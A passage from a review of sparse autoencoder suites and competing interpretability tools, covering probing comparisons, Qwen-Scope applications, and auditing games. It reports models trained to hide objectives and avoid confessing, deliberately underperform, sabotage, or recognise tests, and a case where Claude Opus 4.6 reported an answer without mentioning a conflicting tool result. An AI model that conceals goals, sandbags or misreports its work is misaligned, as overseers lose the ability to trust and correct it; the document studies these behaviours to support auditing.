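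He thought it fairer to let people use their understanding of the latents, for example by removing those that look irrelevant. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar on three of their datasets with changed test examples, using a language model to judge relevance from the latents' descriptions. On two of them, cutting the probe from eight latents to the most relevant one raised the AUC by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than changing the test examples had lowered it. Three datasets with automatic descriptions are too few to settle whether a careful person would do better.

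Marks thought that most of the value of interpretability lies in cases where no data can isolate the unwanted behaviour. For instance, a team may know that its classifier relies on gender but have no labelled examples that separate gender from profession. Someone who understands the latents can still switch off the ones for gender. Marks accepted that deleting gendered words also works well in the standard version of this task, which weakens the evidence for the idea but not the idea itself. Another participant doubted that cases without suitable data would be common if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

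Neel Nanda, a member of the DeepMind team, replied that the probing experiment was only one of his reasons for changing his mind. Several downstream tasks had failed, problems such as absorption had emerged, and the few successes seemed narrow or contrived. He argued that if people justify SAEs on practical grounds, SAEs should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been content with a result close to the linear probe's, but the size of the gap suggested to him that the SAEs had failed to find the right concept, either because the model has no single concept of harmful intent or because the SAEs were poor.

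The comparison can't show which of those two explanations is right. If the model has no such concept, an SAE that leaves it out is working correctly, as Marks argues. Nanda's argument works better as a rule for deciding where to spend effort. Whatever the cause of the gap, a team that needs to detect harmful requests should train a linear probe, and that task doesn't justify the cost of a suite.

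The two agreed more on what SAEs are still good for. Nanda thought most of their attractive uses were in discovery and generating hypotheses, and Marks said he had always treated them as an approximate tool that groups activations and loosely connects the groups to how the model works. Discovery is hard to score in the comparisons above because each one starts with a concept that somebody has already named.

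## Reported uses by builders and outside researchers

People who report using a suite have usually chosen the task themselves, so their reports are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison. The strength of that evidence depends mainly on what they compared the suite with. Deng and colleagues, who base their case for Qwen-Scope on its applications, give the most examples. *Qwen-Scope* presents six: steering, benchmark analysis, toxicity classification, safety data and two changes to training.

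Both steering examples are single cases. When a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese, the team ranked latents by how strongly they fired on the answer, found one for Chinese text and suppressed it. The answer then stayed in English. In the other case, the team strengthened a latent for classical Chinese, and the model continued a modern story in a classical style. They don't report how often either intervention works, or whether an instruction in the prompt would have had the same effect.

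### Toxic text and redundant benchmarks

For the toxicity classifier, the team took about 5,000 texts in each of 13 languages, half of them toxic, and used 4,000 per language to find suitable latents. A latent counted as firing on a text if it was active on any token. For each latent they computed

$$\Delta=\text{share of toxic texts on which it fires}-\text{share of clean texts on which it fires}.$$

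They kept the one to ten latents with the largest Δ at a given layer, and classified a new text as toxic if any of them fired. Suppose a latent fires on 90% of toxic texts and 8% of clean ones. With equal numbers of both, its precision (the share of flagged texts that are toxic) is 92% and its recall (the share of toxic texts it flags) is 90%. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.91.

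In English, the best layer scored above 0.90 in both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.67 for flagging every text. The team picked the best layer using the test texts, which inflates the scores, but probably not by much, because the layer with the largest Δ in the discovery data was usually the best one or close to it.

The SAE-based classifier kept about 99% of its performance with a tenth of the discovery data. Deng and colleagues give this as a reason to use an SAE instead of training a classifier, but they didn't train one for comparison. Their method also needs labels, and they could have trained a linear probe on the same labels and activations. Kantamneni and colleagues found no advantage for SAE probes when labels were scarce, so the comparison could easily have favored the linear probe.

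A list of insults would have been another useful baseline, since a latent that fires on common insults would do well under this rule. Latents found in English also worked well on Russian and French, so matching English words can't be the whole explanation. They did much worse on Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic. Users can trace each of the classifier's positive decisions to a particular latent and token, an advantage that F1 doesn't measure.

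The benchmark analysis addresses a different problem. Developers test their models on many benchmarks, and would like to know which questions they could drop without changing how the models rank. To find out directly, they have to run many models on every question. Deng and colleagues estimated it from the latents that fire on the last token of each question in a single model. Their measure is

$$\hat{R}=\frac{c_1+c_2+\dots+c_N}{|F|},$$

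where $N$ is the number of questions, $|F|$ is the number of different latents that the whole benchmark activates, and $c_n$ is the average share of those latents that $n$ random questions activate.

If all three questions in a benchmark activate the same two latents, one question already covers both, so each $c_n$ is 1 and the redundancy is 3/2 = 1.5. If each question instead activates two latents of its own, there are six latents, coverage rises from 1/3 to 2/3 to 1, and the redundancy is 2/6 = 0.33.

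Across 17 benchmarks, this measure had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the redundancy the team observed in the scores of 26 model checkpoints. Benchmark size could explain part of this, because a random tenth of a large benchmark ranks models more reliably than a random tenth of a small one, and each extra question tends to activate fewer new latents. However, GSM8K, with 1,319 maths problems, was more redundant than MMLU-Redux, with 3,000 questions, so size isn't the whole explanation. The team didn't report how well size alone, or the similarity of the questions' wording, would have predicted redundancy.

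They also compared pairs of benchmarks. MATH, a set of competition problems, activates 63% of the latents that GSM8K activates, and the team concludes that developers who use MATH can safely drop GSM8K. This conclusion goes further than the evidence. Across 28 pairs of benchmarks, the overlap in latents had a correlation of 0.68 with the similarity of model scores, or 0.76 after the team corrected for general ability, and even the higher figure leaves more than 40% of the variation unexplained.

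### Training data and training methods

Developers teach models to refuse harmful requests partly by training them on example requests with suitable answers, but these examples often omit rare kinds of harm. Deng and colleagues looked for such gaps with an SAE for layer 30 of Qwen3-8B. A language model picked out the safety-relevant latents from their descriptions, and the team checked which of these never activated on a sample of existing data. GPT-4 then wrote requests based on the descriptions of those inactive latents, and GPT-3.5 wrote most of the answers. The team kept an example only if it activated the intended latent.

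The new data activated 99.74% of the target latents, but the team had selected the examples to do this, so the results after training are more informative. Every model in the table also trained on 50,000 general instructions. "Real" examples come from an existing dataset, and accuracy is 100% minus the average of the two error rates.

| Safety examples | Successful attacks | Harmless requests refused | Accuracy |
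|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 3.5% | 61.75% |
| 8,000 real | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 40,000 real | 16.5% | 43.0% | 70.25% |
| 120,000 real | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |
| 200,000 real | 24.0% | 19.0% | 78.50% |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 random synthetic | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 targeted synthetic | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |

With targeted examples, the model's accuracy was within a point of what it reached with 120,000 real ones, and 5.75 points higher than with random synthetic examples. The whole gain came from refusing fewer harmless requests. Attacks succeeded slightly more often than with random examples, so a developer who mainly wanted to stop attacks would have no reason to prefer the targeted data. All the rates are multiples of half a percent, which suggests that the team tested about 200 requests of each kind. If so, attacks differed by eight requests, which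 could be chance, and refusals by 31, which probably isn't.

This is still the most convincing of the six applications, because the random examples provide a comparison without an SAE. A stronger comparison would have a language model list kinds of harm that the existing data covers poorly and write examples of them.

The first change to training concerns answers that switch to the wrong language. The team found that a latent for Chinese activates more and more strongly over the tokens before an unwanted switch to Chinese. They therefore penalised the latents for a language during fine-tuning (further training on example answers) whenever these exceeded their usual level on text in other languages. The table gives the percentage of answers with unwanted Chinese, Russian or Korean after training on 210,000 examples. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning. Deng and colleagues don't explain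 the method they label "Penalty".

| Method | 1.7B: Chinese | Russian | Korean | 8B: Chinese | Russian | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuning and GRPO | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Fine-tuning and "Penalty" | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Fine-tuning with the SAE penalty | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

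The SAE penalty did best in every column, though only narrowly for Chinese in the larger model. With 110,000 training examples, however, GRPO was slightly better for Russian in the 8B model, at 0.06% against 0.07%. Scores on seven benchmarks changed by −2.9 to +2.4 points, so the team's claim that the method maintains general ability is a little generous.

The comparison does not include the same penalty applied to a difference-in-means direction for each language. The difference-in-means method needs no SAE, and it steered language far better in the result that Lamsiyah and colleagues reviewed.

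The second change concerns answers that repeat the same text endlessly. A direct penalty would be risky because the latents involved also fire on useful repetition, such as copying the options of a multiple-choice question. The team first tried to use steering to generate better answers for reinforcement learning, but steering couldn't produce correct reasoning, and they then used it to generate bad answers instead. In this kind of training, the model writes several answers to each question and learns from their relative rewards. The team steered one answer in each group towards repetition so that the model could learn from a failure it would otherwise rarely produce.

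On about 10,000 test prompts, repetition fell to a very low level in all three models, while ordinary reinforcement learning reduced it only modestly. Scores rose by 2.3 to 5.8 points on a multilingual maths benchmark and fell by 0.7 to 2.1 points on instruction following. These results show that adding bad answers helps, but not that an SAE is needed to produce them. A simple control would be to make repetitive answers without an SAE, for example by pasting one paragraph into an answer twenty times.

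None of the six applications includes a trained probe. Nearly all of them use Qwen3 models, although four of the seven models in the suite are Qwen3.5. The team doesn't name the model behind the benchmark analysis. Covering every layer helped with the toxicity classifier because the team could search all layers for the best one.

Another team at Alibaba also used an application to argue for its suite. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers chat versions of Qwen3 and reports reconstruction figures and a case study in steering models towards refusal.

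### Planning in small and large models

Outside researchers have mostly used open suites to study how models work. Hanna and Ameisen used an existing open set of transcoders to study planning in Qwen-3 models from 0.6B to 14B. They counted a model as planning only if a latent for a future word causes the model to write that word and also shapes the words leading up to it. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", the second condition requires latents for "accountant" to influence the choice of "an", and they traced "an" to those latents.

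Only the 14B model reliably wrote "an" where it was needed, but the 4B and 8B models also had some planning latents. When the researchers made these latents five times as strong on sentences the models had got wrong, the models wrote "an" much more often. Strengthening random latents did not help. The researchers note that probes could also test for planning, but they would need new probes for each task, and probes would reveal less about the steps in between.

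Results on rhyming couplets were mostly negative. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time, and steering the rhyme latents at the end of the first line often changed the second line's rhyme. But the words before the new rhyme didn't lead up to it any better than the original words did. Researchers at Anthropic had found more planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where latents for possible rhyme words were active at the line break before the second line. Their intervention changed the rhyme only when they applied it there.

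In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested how far the Claude result extends to four open-weights models with up to 2.6 billion parameters, using six open CLTs and one consumer graphics card. Jacopin had previously described similar experiments on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B as a replication of the Claude result, a claim the new tests weakened. In seven combinations of model, CLT and rhyme, the intervention worked only at the last token of the prompt or the one before it, right next to the rhyme word. Intervening at the line break had no effect on the rhyme.

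Those prompts ended just before the rhyme, so the models had little left to plan. Jacopin therefore had them write the whole last line and steered at the line break. On Gemma, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 cases, but the rhyme at the end did not change. Jacopin also tested Gemma without a transcoder, replacing the model's entire activation at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could be due to chance.

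Jacopin also found that the code for the earlier analysis had read activations from the wrong place in the model, which made the rhyme latents look active at the last token. Their strength there was zero when activations were read from the place the CLT had been trained on. Suite builders can help prevent such errors by documenting exactly where each dictionary reads.

These results don't refute the Claude finding. The open models are hundreds of times smaller, and their CLTs are much narrower. Jacopin also identified latents by the words they promote, so the tests could miss a plan that takes another form. Jacopin calls the result a boundary condition.

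Results also varied widely with the CLT and the latent chosen. The injected word reached a probability of 0.48 on Gemma and 0.85 on Llama with one developer's CLTs, but stayed below 0.00001 in four tests with another developer's standard CLTs for Qwen3. Jacopin attributes this difference to the CLTs, but the two developers covered different models, which may explain part of it. On Qwen3-0.6B, swapping one injected latent for another in the same CLT raised the effect from 3.5 to 33,860 times the baseline probability. Testing one latent in one CLT could therefore show either a large effect or almost none.

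Suites for several model families make it easier to check whether a finding generalizes. Hanna and Ameisen said they could not compare families because they lacked transcoders for similarly capable models. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) repeated a Qwen-3 analysis of how AI agents handle stored memories on two sizes of Gemma 3, using Gemma Scope 2 transcoders, with random latents from the same layers as a control. Circuits for managing memories were detectable at 1B, but circuits for writing and reading them were detectable only at 4B. They appeared in the same order in Qwen-3.

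### Latents that respond to something simpler

Several groups have reported finding SAE latents for reasoning by looking for latents that fire more on step-by-step solutions than on other text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested this method, mostly on Gemma Scope 2. For each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset, they took the 100 latents that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text. They inserted a few of the words that most activate each latent, such as "wait", into web text without reasoning. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the latents responded.

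For 248 of the latents that did not respond, the researchers used Gemini 3 Pro to guess what each one detects, then to write ordinary text meant to activate the latent and paraphrase reasoning so that the latent would not activate. They judged none of the 248 to be a genuine reasoning latent. Many activated on phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

The first test is strong evidence against the earlier interpretations, because adding three words to a web page doesn't turn it into reasoning. The second is very demanding, since Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples. Running the same procedure on latents known to track a simpler concept would show how often any latent passes. Ma and colleagues point out that a model could spread reasoning over many latents, which their tests of individual latents would not detect.

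Deng and colleagues chose their toxicity latents by a similar contrast. A classifier can work well with latents that only detect typical words, if those words reliably indicate toxicity. Using such latents to explain how a model works is riskier.

Finding the same latent repeatedly also does not show that intervening on it will reliably help. In *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026), 22 translation-related latents recurred across four combinations of prompt and languages in Gemma 2 2B, and another 22 did so in Gemma 3 4B. When the researchers intervened on these latents one at a time, only one in each model improved translation in most of the 23 language settings tested.

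Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, used Gemma Scope 2 to study how fine-tuning changes a model's internals. Chopra fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3 1B on logical inference, maths, refusals or software tool use, and compared each copy with the original. The activations before and after training had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96, but the SAE latents changed much more, with a similarity as low as 0.56 in layer 22. Chopra concludes that there was a large change in meaning even though the activations stayed stable.

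The thresholds in the SAE could produce much of this difference. Suppose two latents each read one entry of the activation and fire only above 1. If the activation changes from (1.05, 0.95) to (0.95, 1.05), the latents change from (1.05, 0) to (0, 1.05). The cosine similarity between the old and new activations is 0.995, but between the old and new latents it is zero. To show that the effect is specific to fine-tuning, Chopra would need to compare fine-tuning with random changes of the same size.

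Chopra also reports that safety training, unlike the other tasks, mainly affects early layers, with 30 changed latents in layer 7 and 10 in layer 22. However, the method collects the ten most affected latents for each unusual direction of change, so these counts reflect only three such directions in layer 7 and one in layer 22. That is too little evidence for a general claim about safety training. The suite let one independent researcher run this study on a small model, but the study lacked controls that the suite couldn't provide.

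### Finding concepts nobody has named

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are most useful for discovering unknown concepts, even if other methods are better for acting on known ones. Probing and steering require a researcher to name a concept first. An SAE's dictionary supplies a list of candidates, so a researcher who asks what makes people click on a headline might learn that it is surprise, a familiar idea they hadn't known to look for.

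Their two main examples are Movva and others' method for generating hypotheses about texts such as headlines and speeches in Congress, and Anthropic's circuit studies of Claude. Neither used an open suite. The researchers in the first example trained SAEs on the texts they wanted to study, and Anthropic used its own CLT. Both examples support SAEs as a method, but support ready-made suites only indirectly.

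Some work with open suites fits the argument better. Through Gemma Scope latents, Kantamneni and colleagues found mislabelled sentences, and Smith and colleagues found a formatting difference in their own training data. The safety examples for Qwen3-8B also fit, since the team used latents to find gaps that nobody had listed.

Discovery still needs baselines, such as the logistic regression that exposed some of the same data faults, or a language model that reads two sets of texts and proposes differences between them. The findings also need checking, because the reasoning latents that Ma and colleagues tested had looked like discoveries. If discovery is the main use, specifying what a suite should do is also harder, since nobody can list in advance what it should find.

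### Downloads, hosting and papers

On 24 May 2026, about three weeks after *Qwen-Scope* was released, the model card for one of its 14 groups of SAEs showed only 168 downloads in the previous month. Download counts are a rough guide to use, because one copy can serve a whole research group and a script can download the same file many times. By June, Neuronpedia had a page where visitors could browse *Qwen-Scope* latents but could not yet run their own text through the model.

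Research papers show more clearly who uses the suites. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tested Gemma Scope 2 and its public labels to audit tools that "practitioners actually use", and repeated the main analysis with Llama Scope. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (October 2026) used SAEs from the first Gemma Scope, for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, more than two years after that suite's release.

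Both of these papers are about SAEs themselves, as are *Recurrence Is Not Enough* and the work of Ma and colleagues. Of the six 2026 papers discussed here that use a Gemma suite, only Chopra's study and the one on agent memory use it mainly to learn something else about a model. A paper that finds a fault in a suite adds as much to the suite's citation count as one that uses it to solve a problem. High use therefore shows that researchers want the files, but not that the files help them do something they couldn't do as well with a simpler method.

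Researchers may also choose a suite because it is free and ready to use, even when it doesn't quite fit their question. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) instead trained their own cross-layer transcoders, despite the higher cost, because comparing five languages fairly required training on equal amounts of text in each.

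## Auditing exercises and newer tools that compete with dictionaries

Auditing exercises let researchers score discovery. One group trains a model to have a hidden objective or behaviour, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find it. This resembles a safety use that people often claim for SAEs, which is finding out before release whether a model has learned something its developers didn't intend.

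### Anthropic's auditing game

In 2025, Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit the errors of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. The model first trained on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them and to conceal that it was doing so. To win, investigators had to find the reason for the odd behaviour, not just notice examples of it such as chocolate in an omelette recipe.

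*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) reports that three of four teams won an auditing exercise. The winners had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth team could only send the model prompts. The winners used SAEs among other tools, but they could also search the training data, so the result doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaced the teams with an AI agent that questions the model and uses the tools by itself. The agent won 13% of the time, or 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of several agents. The keys to winning were interpretability tools and semantic search, which finds passages in the training data by meaning.

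Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training text left out the invented study. The first SAE may have been only an indirect way of searching for the incriminating documents, or SAEs may learn only concepts that appear often enough in their training text.

Either explanation is a problem for open suites. Builders train a suite once, on general text, without knowing which modified model an auditor will want to examine or what will be hidden in it. An auditor who has the right data could train a more suitable SAE, but could also search that data directly, which takes much less work.

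### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a larger version of the exercise, this time on an open-weights model. They trained 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or praising everything that Anthropic researchers write. They taught each behaviour in two ways, from example chats or from documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess (14 × 2 × 2 = 56).

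The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right. The agent made 16 attempts at each model with each tool.

One of the tools was Goodfire's SAE for layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers ran 50 general prompts through the model, listed the 50 most active latents at each token, and had a language model discard the positions where those latents had no common theme. Other tools worked only with text. In prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's reply. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own, and in text completion, it continues plain text without a chat format. In the "scaffolded" versions, a second language model writes many varied prompts and runs them all.

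| Tool, in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Goodfire SAE | Little benefit on any type of model |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools needed no access to the model's activations. Tools that used activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. On models trained more strongly against confessing, they did slightly worse on average than chat alone.

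The SAE had one clear success, on a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation. The agent found the bias in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE, whose latents pointed it towards AI governance. But it found the bias in 15 of 16 attempts with each of two scaffolded tools. The model was also one of 12 that the researchers had used while developing their tools, so it isn't a completely fresh test for any of them.

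Another case suggests that the agent was partly at fault. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and coding. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A stronger agent or an experienced person might make better use of the same latents.

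The test also put SAEs at a disadvantage in other ways. It used a single layer, and Goodfire had removed "toxic" latents that an auditor might want. Goodfire had trained the SAE on activations from the ordinary Llama model, not the altered copies, though an auditor with an off-the-shelf suite would face the same mismatch. The researchers released versions of their models based on Qwen3 14B, for which open transcoders exist, so others could repeat the comparison with transcoders.

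*AuditBench* can't measure false alarms, because every model has something to find and nine wrong guesses carry no penalty. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included two harmless models in a smaller exercise at Anthropic. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither harmless one. But those three hadn't been trained in concealment, so this was an easier test of detection.

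Auditors sometimes need activations. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a game in which prompting alone could not identify models that deliberately underperformed. They also cite Minder and others, whose agent used a simple technique that needs no dictionary to compare a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning significantly more accurately than prompting methods did.

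### Describing an activation in words

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs). Like an SAE, an NLA compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed version is a few short paragraphs of English. An NLA consists of two language models. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one word in a fixed prompt and writes a description of it. The reconstructor produces an approximation of the original activation from the description alone.

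Training has two stages:

1. Both models start as copies of the model under study, but at this point the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation as input. The researchers therefore have Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model would probably be attending to at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to write these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. After this stage, an NLA typically explains 30 to 40% of the variance.
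2. The two models then train together on the rebuilding error. For each activation, the verbalizer writes several descriptions and the reconstructor turns each one back into an activation. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient training. Gradients can't pass through a choice of words, so the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error. A penalty stops it from drifting too far from its starting point.

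If $h$ is the activation and $z$ the description, the error is

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert h-\text{AR}(z)\rVert^2,$$

where $\text{AR}$ is the reconstructor. Suppose, as in the earlier recipe example, that the first axis stands for recipes and the second for Italian text, and the activation is (0.6, 0.8). From "a recipe", the reconstructor produces (1, 0), a squared error of 0.80. From "an Italian recipe", it produces (0.8, 0.6), an error of 0.08. The second description earns the higher reward, so the verbalizer becomes more likely to write it, while the reconstructor learns to turn it into something closer to (0.6, 0.8).

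The finished NLAs explained 60 to 80% of the variance, but this doesn't guarantee that their descriptions are true. If the verbalizer always wrote "a French poem" for Italian recipes, and the reconstructor learned to turn that phrase into (0.6, 0.8), the error would be zero. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions or translating them into French, and found that reconstruction got only slightly worse. This test would miss a consistent mislabelling like the French poem, because a paraphrase keeps the wrong label. But the team also compared descriptions with known facts about the text or the model's behaviour, and the match improved during training, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification test with Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy rose from 83% to 86%.

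### NLAs in the auditing game

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then returned to the 2025 model. They trained an NLA and an SAE on activations from the same layer, using general text that didn't include the invented study. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the model with various combinations of tools.

With an NLA, the agent could find the hidden objective without training data. In a typical success, it got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and found phrases such as "known reward model biases" in the NLA's descriptions of the activations. SAEs didn't reliably help in any combination. They had latents for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects them.

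Noqta, a technology website, reports success rates of 12 to 15% with NLAs and under 3% with the tools they were compared against. That is a large relative improvement, but an auditor relying on a single run would still miss the objective about six times in seven. When the agent could search the original pretraining text, which contained the invented study, search alone worked well and the NLA added nothing. Agents did worse when they could also search the data from later training, because they spent most of their effort there.

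The comparison also favours NLAs because the verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already held some information about the Oxford study, while the SAE had to learn everything from general text. The verbalizer's references to reward models may have come partly from that information rather than from the activation it was given. To check, the researchers could give the same verbalizer activations from an ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku and see whether its output still refers to reward models. The distinction matters to anyone who wants to know what the model was representing at that moment, though perhaps not to an auditor who only needs a useful clue.

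Success also depended on the layer. An NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned specific preferences but not reward models. An auditor who doesn't know the answer can't tell beforehand which layer will reveal it, so suites that cover every layer have an advantage here.

### Invented details

NLAs produce made-up claims, a fault that SAEs largely avoid. For a text about Korean historical records, the output of the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 falsely stated that the text mentioned a particular chronicle. Such errors were common, and further training did not make them rarer.

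Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and that claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Deleting a true claim from a description also tended to harm reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this effect was too noisy to determine whether an individual claim was true.

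All of these checks concern the text the model was reading, which anyone can look up. The most interesting claims, about what the model was "thinking", can't be checked this way. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an independent test, therefore calls even an absurd description "implausible" instead of false. If the text is a baking recipe and the description is about dogs, the description is probably wrong, but the model could conceivably have represented dogs.

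The best evidence on such claims comes from tests for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. On 16 sets of test prompts, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's answers and checked whether any of the descriptions mentioned a test. On ten of the sets, the descriptions mentioned a test for more than 5% of answers, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected one. The descriptions mentioned a test for two of 50 real coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing tests. The rate fell or stayed the same when the team rewrote the prompts to look more realistic.

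So the measure moves in the right direction, but its level is hard to interpret. In a scenario that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the NLA detected less awareness than Opus 4.6 had expressed in its answers. The 50 tokens mostly fell outside the relevant sentences, and even tokens right next to those sentences showed no sign of awareness.

### What NLAs cost and which ones are public

The second stage of training an NLA for one layer of Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, or nearly 600 GPU hours. Using an NLA is also slow because it writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript means generating about five million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider longer transcripts impractical. An SAE needs only a small calculation per token, so it could screen far more text.

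Anthropic released training code and finished NLAs for several popular open models, and visitors can try them on Neuronpedia. The Claude NLAs are not public. The team developed the method on open models including Gemma 3 27B, and Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of that model. Researchers outside Anthropic could therefore train hidden behaviours into it and compare the two tools.

### Whether single neurons are already readable

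A second challenge disputes the reason for building dictionaries at all. Each MLP sublayer contains thousands of neurons, units that each compute one number. Researchers turned to SAEs because these neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, argued that the field had misread much of the evidence for this mixing. Cammarata works at Goodfire, which released the two Llama SAEs, and co-wrote the 2020 paper that made one of these seemingly mixed neurons famous.

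That neuron, in an image model called InceptionV1, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now says that it responds to a V shape they share. It also fires for foxes' faces and the corners of pool tables, and round shapes suppress it. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a revision of 30 October clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars.

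Cammarata thinks most neurons that look confused grew by spreading from one idea to related ones. For example, a neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes figures from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. About 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's response, counted separately) had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

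If this is right, many of the problems with dictionaries stop mattering. Neurons come with the model, so nobody has to train them or wait for a suite. They have no reconstruction error and don't depend on the random seed of a separate training run. Earlier evidence for using neurons comes from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents and introduced a method for tracing circuits directly through them. Neurons compete most directly with transcoders. They are less able to replace SAEs on attention outputs and the residual stream, which have no MLP neurons to read.

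Neel Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", as IBTimes UK reported in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thought the essay defines a neuron with one meaning too loosely, and that several of its example neurons still have multiple meanings. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. In the same summary, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model.

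GPT-2 XL is an example of how much the definition matters. In 2023, at OpenAI, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the model's neurons. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* now reports that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The tools have improved, but researchers are also more willing to count a few related meanings as one, and Mowshowitz points out that the old and new percentages don't measure the same thing.

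The audit needs a control because people and language models are both good at finding something in common between any two things. Heap and colleagues' randomised models were such a control for SAE latents. A researcher could mix the texts that most activate two unrelated neurons, present them as if they came from a single neuron, and see how often the audit still finds one main job. If it did so for half of these mixtures, the 90% figure would be much less impressive.

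Nanda also objects that even correct labels for individual neurons could miss what the neurons do in combination. A neuron for pointed objects might take part in a plan to seize power when it fires together with one for socks, and neither label would reveal this. A thousand neurons form almost 500,000 pairs. The objection applies equally to SAE latents, so it is no reason to prefer a dictionary, but it limits what a complete set of labels would achieve.

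### Where suites still have a use

For finding hidden behaviour, current evidence favours well-organised prompting first, then a search of the training data if the auditor has it, and an NLA if neither works. An open suite comes after these, but it can be a good way to check their results. In one test, Opus 4.6 used a rigged calculator that returned 492 instead of the correct 491, and reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. The team then traced the circuit through SAE latents and found a latent for "ends with 91" already active on the original problem. An SAE is a simple calculation on the activation, so it has less capacity than a language model to produce a false finding of this kind.

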